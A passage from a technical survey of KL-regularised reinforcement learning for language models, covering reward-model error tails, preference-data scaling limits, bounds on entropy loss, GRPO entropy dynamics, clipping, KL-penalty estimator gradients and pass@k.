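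Replacing the KL penalty with a filter that keeps only outputs with a high proxy reward doesn't help if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues show that as the filter's threshold rises, the average true reward of the outputs that pass approaches that of unselected outputs, because almost all of them pass due to a large error. But if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

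Their theorem shows that such bad models exist, but not whether training would produce them. An output with a probability of one in 10¹² will practically never appear in a training run, so the model would have to reach it gradually through similar outputs with rising rewards. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They think a fixed KL budget would probably fail as well, but support this with a toy model rather than a proof.

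They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For one, Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards of 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.02. These results are reassuring about the two models, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to measure events as rare as one in a billion, which are the ones that matter here. The tests also measured the tail of the reward, which may differ from the tail of its error.

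Verifiable rewards are bounded, which rules out the catastrophic case, but they can still be wrong. Suppose 10% of the reference model's outputs are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass the check. The target distribution multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. As β approaches zero, the share of outputs that pass approaches 100%, and one in eleven passing outputs is wrong, the same share as under π0. Accuracy still rises from 10% to 91%.

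### Limits from the amount of preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of human comparisons to the square-root law. In their model, responses have independent normal true rewards with variance σ², and only a share s of all responses suits a given prompt. A developer with M comparisons can then achieve a true gain of at most

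σ √(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2sM)}).

The part with KL is the square-root law. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which 2sM suit the prompt on average. The data contain no information about other responses, so no method can do better than choosing the best of those 2sM. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(sM), since a smaller one wastes data and a larger one risks optimising errors. If s were 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the data limit by only 37%.

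They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Reweighting the samples by the target formula instead of using best-of-n gave nearly the same results.

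The experiment shows clearly that returns to preference data diminish quickly. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because a line in log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%) and slightly better when simulated noise flipped about a third of the labels. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies when there was no noise. The test prompts were absent from the preference data, so the proxies must have generalised from other prompts, which the theory represents only through the constant s. Without a way to measure s, a developer can use the rule to decide how the KL budget should grow with the data, but not how large to make it.

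## How much diversity a given KL divergence can cost

A trained model's entropy equals its cross-entropy with the reference model π0 minus its KL divergence from π0. Limiting the KL divergence does not stop the cross-entropy from falling, and that fall can reduce entropy by far more than the divergence does. Suppose π0 gives one stock answer 90% of the time and otherwise picks uniformly among e²⁰⁰⁰ long texts. Its entropy is about 200 nats. A model that always gives the stock answer has zero entropy, yet its KL divergence from π0 is only log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. A useful bound on the trained model's entropy therefore requires more information about how π0 distributes its probability, in addition to π0's entropy and the KL divergence.

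### The price of giving only one answer

No output has a surprisal under π0 below the min-entropy of π0. The cross-entropy is an average of such surprisals, so it cannot be lower either, and subtracting the divergence gives

H(π) ≥ H_min(π0) − KL(π‖π0).

This follows directly from the definitions. The table applies it to the four metaphors about time, with rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.

| Distribution | KL from π0 (nats) | Lower limit on entropy | Actual entropy |
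|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 0.916 | 1.280 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.037 | 0.879 | 1.137 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.539 |
| Target, β = 0.01 | 0.916 | 0.00037 | 0.00038 |

At β = 0.01, the limit is nearly exact because almost all the probability is on the river, the most likely output under π0. If the four rewards were reversed, the target would shift to the candle, with a divergence of up to 2.30 nats, and the limit would be negative.

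The min-entropy of π0 is also the smallest KL budget that allows a model to collapse to a single output. A model that always gives the output y has a KL divergence of −log π0(y) from π0, which is smallest when y is π0's most likely output. This minimum can be low even when π0 is very varied. If π0 gives the same refusal 1% of the time, its min-entropy is at most about 4.6 nats, whatever the other 99% looks like.

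*ProteinZero* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator of protein sequences on a reward with a KL penalty. It proves that complete collapse to a single output is not optimal for any positive β, as long as π0 can produce at least two outputs. Moving a small probability ε to a second output changes the average reward in proportion to ε, but it reduces the KL divergence by roughly ε log(1/ε), which outweighs the change in reward when ε is small enough. As with the similar guarantee from Juneja and colleagues, the second output can still be too rare to matter.

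### A limit for long texts

The min-entropy depends on one output only. The square-root law for rewards leads to a limit that uses the whole distribution. Mroueh states that law for rewards, but it holds for any function of the output, including log π0(y). If log π0 is sub-Gaussian under π0 with variance factor s², training can raise its average by at most √(2s² KL). The cross-entropy is minus that average, so it can fall by at most the same amount, and

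H(π) ≥ H(π0) − KL(π‖π0) − √(2s² KL(π‖π0)).

If an answer has 500 independent tokens, each with an entropy of 0.4 nats and a surprisal variance of 0.4, then H(π0) = 200 nats and s² = 200. The figures in the table are approximate because they assume log π0 is normally distributed.

| KL from π0 (nats) | Largest fall in cross-entropy | Lowest possible entropy | Effective number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
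| 0 | 0 | 200 | 10⁸⁷ |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 193.6 | 10⁸⁴ |
| 1 | 20.0 | 179.0 | 10⁷⁸ |
| 10 | 63.2 | 126.8 | 10⁵⁵ |
| 50 | 141.4 | 8.6 | about 5,300 |

At a divergence of 10 nats, entropy can fall by 73 nats, from about 200 to about 127. The KL term accounts for 10 of those 73 nats, and the other 63 come from moving probability to text that was already more probable under π0. This drop occurs when the model is π0 raised to the power 1.32 and rescaled to sum to 1. Typicality bias, the tendency of annotators to favour familiar text, has the same effect on equally good answers when its strength α is about a third of β.

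Most rewards do not favour probable text so consistently. If the reward and log π0 are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the target with a KL divergence of 10 nats has an entropy of 190 − 63ρ nats. This is 190 nats when ρ = 0, equal to the entropy of π0 when ρ = −0.16, and 253 nats when ρ = −1, where the reward favours improbable text as strongly as possible. A reported KL divergence of 10 nats is therefore compatible with either a large loss or a large gain in entropy.

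The variance factor s² matters just as much, and variation in length can make it very large. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have 250 tokens and the other half 750, again with 0.4 nats per token. The total entropy is still about 200 nats, but s² is now about 10,200, and at 10 nats of divergence the limit is far below zero. This is a real weakness of KL budgets, because a model that always chooses the short form diverges by only log 2, or 0.69 nats, and its entropy drops to 100 nats. Users might not miss anything, though, since the short answers may contain all the same ideas.

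### Limits on the most likely output

Best-of-n can return an output y only if at least one of the n draws produced it, which has probability at most nπ0(y). Best-of-n therefore raises the probability of any output by at most a factor of n and lowers the min-entropy by at most log n.

Mroueh published a closely related limit for the Rényi divergences, which include KL divergence as the case of order 1. As the order increases, the Rényi divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities, and Mroueh's limit for best-of-n approaches log n.

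A limit on KL divergence protects against repetition much less than best-of-16 sampling does. If the most likely text under π0 has a probability of one in a million, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. The KL divergence of best-of-16 from π0 is at most 1.84 nats, but another model with a divergence of 1.84 nats could produce that text about 17% of the time by taking a little probability from every other text.

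The reward range also limits how far the min-entropy of the target distribution can fall. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, then Z is at least exp(r_min/β), so no probability grows by more than a factor of exp(R/β), and the min-entropy falls by at most R/β. In the example with four metaphors, R is 1. At β = 1 the limit is 1 nat, and the actual fall is 0.19 nats. At β = 0.1 the limit is 10 nats, which is useless because the min-entropy starts at only 0.916 nats.

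For a pass-or-fail reward the limit is better. If the reference model passes with probability p, the target multiplies the probability of each correct output by

exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β)),

which is always below 1/p. The min-entropy then falls by at most log(1/p), however small β is. On a problem that the reference model solves half the time, no answer becomes more than twice as likely.

### Two limits that are too weak for text

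The best-known inequality relating a change in entropy to a distance between distributions is the Fannes–Audenaert bound. It comes from quantum information theory but also holds for ordinary probabilities. Let T be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, and let N be the number of possible outputs. Then

|H(π) − H(π0)| ≤ T log(N − 1) + h(T),

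where h(T) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability T. Pinsker's inequality, T ≤ √(KL/2), turns this into a limit in terms of KL divergence.

With four metaphors and a divergence of 0.037 nats, T is at most 0.136 and the entropy can fall by at most 0.55 nats. It actually fell by 0.14 nats. For text, the bound is much less useful because N is enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵⁰⁰ texts of 500 tokens, so log N is about 5,410 nats. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the bound allows the entropy to change by 383 nats, although the model in the long-text example has only 200 nats of entropy. For that model, the bound rules out complete collapse only at divergences below about 0.003 nats. The bound has to be this loose because a small share of the probability can hold nearly all the entropy, as when π0 gave a stock answer 90% of the time and nearly all its entropy came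 from the other 10%.

Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit from embeddings. Take two independent outputs of the model and let c be the average cosine similarity of their embeddings, a measure that equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Then

H(π) ≥ −log[(1 + c)/2].

If the average similarity between the two outputs is c, they are identical with probability at most (1 + c)/2, because the similarity is 1 when they are identical and never below −1. The entropy is at least minus the logarithm of the probability that they are identical, so it is at least −log((1 + c)/2). An average similarity of 0.8, which many current models exceed on open-ended prompts, guarantees only 0.105 nats of entropy, or 1.11 effective outputs. Since c cannot be negative, this lower bound never exceeds log 2. Wang and colleagues describe the bound as "a safety valve rather than a strong guarantee".

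### Why a KL budget protects wording better than ideas

Grouping texts by the idea they express cannot increase the KL divergence, by the data-processing inequality. Any limit on the KL divergence between distributions over texts therefore also holds for the corresponding distributions over ideas. This limit is less useful for ideas, though, because they account for so little of the entropy.

Suppose the 200 nats of entropy in the long-text example come from a choice among three equally likely ideas, followed by a choice of wording. The ideas account for log 3, or 1.1 nats, and the wording for 198.9. A model that drops two of the ideas and words the third as before has a divergence of 1.1 nats, well within a limit of 10. Its total entropy falls by about half a percent, and the number of ideas falls from three to one. If the model instead reaches a divergence of 10 nats by making its wording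 less varied, it still has at least about 10⁵⁵ effective texts under the Gaussian approximation.

Removing an idea to which π0 gives probability p requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/(1 − p)). This minimum is 0.41 nats for one of the three ideas, and 0.05 nats for an idea that π0 expresses 5% of the time. A divergence of 10 nats is enough for every answer to express an idea that π0 expresses once in 22,000 answers.

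The penalty does little to prevent this when β is small. Suppose the reward is 0.1 higher for texts that express one particular idea than for texts that express either of the other two. At β = 0.01, the target makes that idea 22,000 times as likely as either of the others. The average reward rises by 0.067, while the penalty for 1.1 nats is only 0.011. Over 500 tokens, the loss of entropy is about 0.002 nats per token, so a developer who monitored only the entropy per token would probably not notice it.

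To guarantee that each of the three ideas keeps a share of at least 5%, the KL divergence would have to stay below 0.24 nats for the whole answer, or about 0.0005 nats per token. A limit this small would also prevent most improvements in quality. For example, a pass rate that starts at 10% could not rise above about 35%.

### Whether higher reward forces a loss among good answers

These limits describe how much diversity a model could lose, but the reward determines whether it has to lose any to score better.

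As shown earlier, when the reward is verifiable, the target distribution that reaches a higher pass rate with the least KL divergence from π0 keeps the relative probabilities that correct answers had under π0. No correct answer becomes less likely under this target, so expected pass@k cannot fall for any k, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) state in *The Invisible Leash*. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the pass rate on a problem rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from 65% to 99.9%.

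A KL budget larger than necessary still leaves room for a loss among correct answers. If the pass rate rises from p to q, the divergence among correct answers is at most

KL_correct ≤ [KL(π‖π0) − d(q‖p)] / q,

where d(q‖p) is the least divergence needed for that rise. In the earlier example, with 5 nats measured after a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence among correct answers can be as high as 3.6 nats. That would be enough to make any answer that had at least 2.7% of the probability among correct answers the only one left. The developer can use the formula to check how much of this diversity might have gone, without having to sort answers into groups.

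The argument treats each prompt separately. When prompts have to share strategies, as in Liu's model, raising the average pass rate can still eliminate a useful strategy, but that loss would come from the network's limits, not from the reward or the KL penalty.

An earlier version of *The Invisible Leash* made the stronger claim that training on a verifiable reward always lowers entropy unless every output has the same reward. Its proof sets H(π) equal to H(π0) − KL(π‖π0), which omits the change in cross-entropy and is correct only when that change is zero, as with a uniform reference model. A later appendix by Wu and colleagues gives a counterexample, the same two-output case used earlier to show entropy rising.

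Another of their theorems concerns support, the set of correct answers that a model can produce at all. It states that training cannot give positive probability to an answer that has zero probability under π0. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition rarely holds in practice, because the final layer of a language model gives every token a positive probability. They therefore add a version for answers whose probability is below a small threshold τ. If a model is within δ nats of π0, one more reward-weighted update leaves such an answer with a probability of at most

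exp(1/β) (τ + √(2δ)),

when the update includes no deliberate exploration and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.0001, δ = 0.01 and β = 1, this permits a probability of 38%, which is hardly negligible. At δ = 0.1 the limit exceeds 1 and excludes nothing.

The data-processing inequality gives a much tighter result for the first case, about 1%. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that rare answers stay rare therefore holds for very small divergences, but not for a divergence of 10 nats, since 9.2 nats is enough to make an answer with a probability of 0.0001 certain. Both theorems limit only what training can add, not what it can remove.

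Wu and colleagues found that trained models failed on some problems that their reference models could solve. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because a model that fails all 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 0.037% (at 95% confidence). But the target distribution cannot have a lower pass rate than the reference model on any problem, so any real losses must come from the training process or from the network's inability to represent the target.

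With graded rewards, some loss of diversity is unavoidable. In the example with four metaphors, the river has a reward of 1 and the next best metaphor has 0.9. A model with an average reward of 0.99 must therefore write about the river at least 90% of the time, regardless of the training method and π0.

*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this limit. Among all distributions with at least a required average reward, the one with the highest entropy is proportional to exp(λr), where λ depends on the requirement. At β = 0.1, the target has an average reward of 0.977 and an entropy of 0.5391 nats. The highest possible entropy at that reward is 0.5396 nats. Almost all of the fall from the reference model's 1.280 nats was therefore necessary to reach that reward, and a different penalty could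 have preserved only about 0.0005 nats more.

Pan and colleagues also look for the distribution with the highest entropy among those with at least the target's average reward and at most its KL divergence from π0. They conclude that it has at least as much entropy as the target. Taken literally, the two requirements rule out any gain in entropy, because the target is the only distribution that meets both, as shown earlier. A developer who wants more entropy must accept a lower average reward or a larger divergence from π0.

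How much diversity a model loses when trained on a graded reward depends on how many outputs score near the top. If it is choosing among four metaphors and one scores clearly higher than the rest, it loses nearly all its diversity. If e¹⁵⁰ different texts have rewards within 0.001 of the maximum, a model can come within 0.001 of the highest possible reward and still have 150 nats of entropy. But those texts may all express the same idea, in which case the model has lost every other idea and its outputs vary only in wording.

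## Entropy loss during training with verifiable rewards

With a pass-or-fail reward, the target distribution keeps the proportions that correct answers had under the reference model π0. Training may not reach this target, because developers update the network in many small gradient steps, estimate each step from a few sampled outputs, and often leave out the KL penalty. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models without the penalty, and entropy per token fell towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Part of such a fall occurs because wrong answers disappear, but whether correct answers disappear too depends on how the gradient steps work.

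### How one update changes entropy

A language model computes a score called a logit for every possible next token, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The theory is simplest if every output y has its own logit z(y), and the same formulas hold for tokens. If an update changes the logits by small amounts Δz(y), the probability of y changes by π(y)(Δz(y) − E[Δz]), and entropy changes by

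ΔH ≈ −Σ π(y) (Δz(y) − E[Δz]) log π(y) = −Cov(log π, Δz).

Entropy falls if an update raises the logits of likely outputs more than those of unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues adapted this rule from a 2025 derivation by Liu.

The change in logits depends on the training algorithm. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives each output y an advantage A(y), equal to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A step of ordinary gradient ascent with step size s changes the logit of y by s π(y) A(y). A natural-gradient step, which measures distance by the change in probabilities instead of the change in parameters, changes it by s A(y). Entropy under natural gradients therefore falls at a rate proportional to Cov(log π, A), the same covariance that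 determines how the entropy of the target distribution changes as β falls.

Cui and colleagues compared this covariance with the measured fall in entropy while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The two curves had similar shapes, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, which would be expected if the model's most common answer to an easy prompt is usually right.

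Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, ran a more precise test on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Across 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, the covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. Because the test takes the change in logits as given, it confirms that the approximation is accurate but does not explain why the logits changed as they did.

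Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, study the effect of a single token. If an update raises only that token's logit, by a small amount ε, then

ΔH ≈ −ε p (H + log p),

where p is the token's probability. Entropy rises if p is below exp(−H) and falls if p is above it. This threshold is one divided by the effective number of tokens. If the four metaphors about time were single tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold would be 0.278. Raising the logit of the river or the thief would lower entropy, and raising that of the weaver or the candle would increase it.

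A real GRPO step changes the other logits too. When it rewards a sampled token k, it raises that token's logit by α(1 − p_k) and lowers every other token's logit by αp_i, where α is the step size times the advantage. Wang and colleagues show that entropy then changes by

ΔH ≈ −α (S_k − Σ p_i S_i), where S_i = p_i (H + log p_i).

Entropy now falls only if the token's score S_k exceeds the average score, so the threshold of exp(−H) no longer applies. In the example, the thief has a score of 0.023 and the average is 0.042, so rewarding the thief raises entropy even though its probability of 0.3 is above the old threshold of 0.278.

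For tokens sampled from the model, the expected value of S_k is the average score. To first order, rewards unrelated to a token's score therefore leave entropy unchanged on average. Entropy falls systematically to first order only if advantages tend to be larger for tokens with high scores.

### Natural and ordinary gradients

Natural-gradient training without a KL penalty passes through the same distributions that a penalty would select. Each output's probability grows at a relative rate equal to its reward minus the current average, which is also how the target changes as 1/β increases. After a training time t, the sum of the step sizes, the model is

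π_t(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(t r(y)).

This is the target for β = 1/t, so stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty. With a pass-or-fail reward, the relative probabilities of the correct answers never change.

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) also solves the case with a penalty. The factor t in the exponent becomes (1 − exp(−βt))/β, which approaches 1/β as training continues. At t = 10, a model trained with β = 0.1 has only reached the target for β ≈ 0.16. A model trained with β = 0.001 has reached the target for β ≈ 0.1, almost exactly where it would be without a penalty. A small penalty coefficient may therefore affect the final model much less than the length of training does.

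Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different path. The logit of y grows at the rate π(y)(r(y) − R), where R is the average reward. If two correct answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the gap between their logits grows at the rate

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − R).

The gap is also the logarithm of the ratio p₁/p₂, so the likelier answer pulls further ahead even though both earn the same reward.

Suppose π0 gives one correct answer with probability 0.2, another with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.7. The training path can be solved exactly because exp(−z₁) − exp(−z₂) and the sum of the three logits both stay constant.

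| Pass rate | Ratio of the two correct answers, natural gradient | Ratio, ordinary gradient | Entropy among correct answers, ordinary gradient (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 2 | 5.0 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 2 | 14 | 0.24 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 43 | 0.11 |

In the limit, only the more likely correct answer keeps any probability, although progress becomes very slow as the pass rate approaches 100%. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast the probabilities move but not the path they follow for a single prompt. A KL penalty would eventually bring the ratio back to 2, but only slowly if β is small. Language models don't have a separate logit for each output, and their outputs share parameters, so the figures illustrate the direction of the effect but not its size in practice.

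### Sampling noise

Entropy can fall even when two answers are equally good and equally likely. By chance, a batch of sampled outputs usually contains more of one than the other, and the update then favours the one that appeared more often.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect by giving every output a reward of 1. The expected update is then zero, and to a first approximation the expected probability of every answer stays the same. But if an update turns a 50–50 split between two answers into 60–40 or 40–60, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. The next batch comes from the new split, so nothing pulls the model back to the old one. Biologists call the equivalent process in small populations genetic drift.

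The theorem by Huang and colleagues assumes that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every update. With two answers and one logit for each, this is true only while neither answer has a probability above about 82%. Beyond that point, a small random update slightly raises entropy on average. The theorem therefore explains why entropy tends to fall from an even split, but it does not prove that noise alone leads to complete collapse.

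Huang and colleagues also tried a reward of −1 for every output. The expected update is still zero, and the theorem again predicts that entropy will fall on average, even though training then penalises the most likely outputs most often, which might be expected to raise entropy. They report that the updates that lowered entropy were rare but particularly large, as the theory implies.

Subtracting the average reward reduces this noise. If every output in a group has a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and the model does not change. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, runs that used such advantages lost less entropy than a run without them and eventually reached a similar training reward. Noise remains whenever a group contains both correct and wrong outputs. This remaining noise and the tendency of ordinary gradients to favor the likelier answer may together explain why nearly every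 run in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with two equally rewarded answers ended with the model giving only one of them.

### Clipping and repeated updates

Generating outputs is slow, so developers often use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model differs from the one that produced the outputs, so the later updates are "off-policy". The training objective corrects for this by weighting each token by ρ, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and limits the size of the change through clipping. With the default thresholds, a token with a positive advantage has no further effect on the update once ρ exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage has no further effect once ρ falls below 0.8. Clipping has no effect in the first update from a batch, because every ratio is 1.

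The upper threshold restrains rare tokens far more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, because its ratio is then only 1.11. The upper threshold therefore tends to reduce diversity, whereas the lower one helps preserve it by stopping training from making a rare token much rarer within one batch.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested both clipping thresholds by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Raising the upper threshold from 1.2 to 1.28 prevented entropy from collapsing and even increased it. Reducing the lower threshold from 0.8 to 0.72 caused the steepest collapse, while raising it to 0.88 made the fall milder than at the default of 0.8. Entropy also fell without clipping, but stayed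 higher than in every run except the one with the higher upper threshold.

When Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch from one to two and then four, entropy fell faster under the default thresholds and rose faster under the higher upper threshold. The extra updates raised the reward on the training problems, but average accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than one percentage point, and the share of test problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell.

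Entropy generally fell further when Jin and colleagues trained on fewer problems, or on a set of similar problems instead of a random set of the same size. Yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000, so a large difference in entropy need not mean a large difference in accuracy.

### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Adding a KL penalty restrains these changes only if the training program gives it the right gradient. Programs estimate the divergence from sampled outputs, and an estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. For an output y drawn from the trained model π, let

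ℓ = log [π(y)/π0(y)].

The average of ℓ is the reverse KL divergence that developers usually intend to penalise. But if the program simply differentiates ℓ for each sampled output, the expected gradient is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇Σ π(y) = 0.

The penalty then adds noise without restraining the model, however large β is, because the calculation ignores how changing the parameters also changes which outputs the model produces. Subtracting βℓ from the reward and treating it as a fixed number, like the rest of the reward, corrects this.

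A popular alternative estimate is exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ, which has the right average and is never negative. If the program differentiates it directly, its expected gradient is −Σ π0(y) ∇log π(y). This is the gradient of the forward divergence KL(π0‖π), so training has a different optimum from the exponential target. The average of the estimate ℓ²/2 is generally wrong, but its expected gradient is that of the reverse divergence. All three results assume that the outputs come from the current model. Programs that apply the formulas token by token compare next-token distributions given text written by the trained model.

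When β = 0.1 and a problem's pass rate under π0 is 10%, the pass rate at the optimum is 99.96% with the reverse penalty and 91% with the forward penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that the forward penalty also keeps the proportions among correct answers.

In principle the forward penalty is better at preventing outputs from disappearing, but this advantage may not hold when the gradient is estimated from samples. Suppose an output's probability has fallen from 1% under π0 to one in a million. When the output appears in a batch, the penalty pushes its probability back up with a weight of 10,000. But it will almost never appear in a batch of a few thousand outputs, so most updates will do nothing to restore it.

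### Is entropy the price of accuracy?

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula describes accuracy and entropy in runs without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

Here R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token on training prompts, and a and b are fitted constants. Because exp(H) is the effective number of next tokens, the formula predicts that accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. At H = 0, the model chooses every token with certainty and predicted accuracy reaches its maximum of b − a.

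The experiments covered four model families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math) with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. For each run, the two constants were enough to fit more than 200 data points. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The constants did not depend on which of the three tested training algorithms was used, and within the Qwen2.5 family they changed smoothly with model size.

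Cui and colleagues conclude that training trades entropy for accuracy, and that accuracy stops improving when entropy runs out. The fit is weaker evidence for this than its precision suggests, because accuracy rose and entropy fell over the same period, and both levelled off. A curve with two free constants might fit such data well even if neither quantity caused the other to change. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may not be universal, since studies with other models or off-policy data had found different patterns of entropy.

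Tan and Hong try to derive the formula from the theory of the target distribution. For a pass-or-fail reward on the natural-gradient path, the KL divergence from the target to the current model depends only on the pass rates of the target and the model. If the target's pass rate is 1 and the model's is R, the divergence is log(1/R), and its exponential is 1/R. When R is close to 1, 1/R is roughly 2 − R, so R is roughly 2 minus the exponential of the divergence. Tan and Hong then replace the divergence with the model's entropy plus a constant.

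The approximation in that last step holds only near the target and requires a particular schedule of step sizes. An unpenalised natural-gradient step of the size they assume would take the model straight to the target. Their H is also the entropy of whole outputs, whereas Cui and colleagues measured entropy per token. If output entropy fell steadily from 240 to 140 nats, the formula would predict nearly all the gain in accuracy within the first few nats, because exp(H) falls by a factor of e with each nat. The derivation therefore does not explain the measured curve.

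A model can become more accurate without a lasting loss of entropy per token. Jin and colleagues tested this directly by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its value before training. Entropy dropped at first and then fluctuated around that value, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. This result does not contradict the fit, which describes only runs without such a bonus.

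Results with other methods support the same conclusion. verl's documentation page *Recipe* (2025) reports results for KL-Cov, a method by Cui and colleagues that penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. When entropy levelled off in the GRPO run, entropy in the KL-Cov run was more than ten times higher. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was 40.6% with KL-Cov and 38.6% with GRPO. The 32-billion-parameter model's was 52.2% with KL-Cov and 45.8% with GRPO.

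More entropy does not reliably mean better performance, however. Jin and colleagues calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy during training on mathematics. The correlation was −0.89 on programming problems, 0.63 on following instructions, and between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics tests. The same change in entropy can evidently accompany a gain in accuracy on one kind of task and a loss on another.

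Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on the same 8,000 problems and found no stable relation between entropy and accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, was still 61.0% for the smaller model and 71.0% for the larger one, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but was not the most accurate method for the smaller model. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size, and two of their tests have 30 problems each. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, but the results still count against a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy.

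### Which entropy disappears

The pattern Cui and colleagues reported has a simpler partial explanation. As described earlier, output entropy equals h(p) + p H_c + (1 − p) H_w, where p is the pass rate and H_c and H_w are the entropies among correct and wrong answers. The first term is at most 0.69 nats, which is negligible for long texts, so entropy is close to a weighted average of H_c and H_w. If wrong answers are more varied than correct ones, entropy falls almost linearly as accuracy rises.

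Suppose H_c stays at 100 nats and H_w stays at 300 nats during training. Raising the pass rate from 30% to 80% then lowers the total entropy by itself, from about 241 to 141 nats.

The same reasoning applies to entropy per token, which is an average over correct and wrong outputs with no extra term for h(p). Accuracy would then be linear in H, whereas the fitted formula is linear in exp(H). The two are hard to tell apart at low entropy, since at 0.1 nats per token exp(H) is 1.105 and 1 + H is 1.1.

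The measurements support the main assumption. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, entropy among wrong answers was usually several times that among correct ones. Yu and colleagues found higher entropy per token in failed outputs for all six methods at both model sizes. To check whether this was only because failed outputs came from harder questions, they repeated the comparison on questions with at least eight correct and eight wrong outputs. The difference remained in all 12 combinations of method and model size, and in 10 it was too large to be explained by chance.

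Training also removes some of the diversity among correct answers. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy, excluding those that reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, and calculated the effective number of strategies before and after training. Language models judged whether the reasoning was valid, and human annotators checked the groupings. Each trained model kept between 84% and 99.9% of the base model's effective number of strategies. These losses are much smaller than the near-total fall in entropy per token under GTPO would suggest.

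Ordinary gradients, sampling noise, clipping and strategies shared across prompts can all cause this loss of strategies. Huang and colleagues found that a strong KL penalty preserves entropy among correct answers but severely limits the gain in accuracy, so they proposed a penalty that applies only to correct answers.

### Pass@k and the dispute over lost abilities

Training may make a model unable to solve problems it could solve before. A direct test of this is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a single problem with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

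Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and the trained model always solves one and never the other. The trained model's average pass@k is 50% at every k, while the base model's rises from 10% at k = 1 to 99.9% at k = 64. The target distribution never lowers the pass rate on any problem, so such a reversal must come from the training process or the network's limits.

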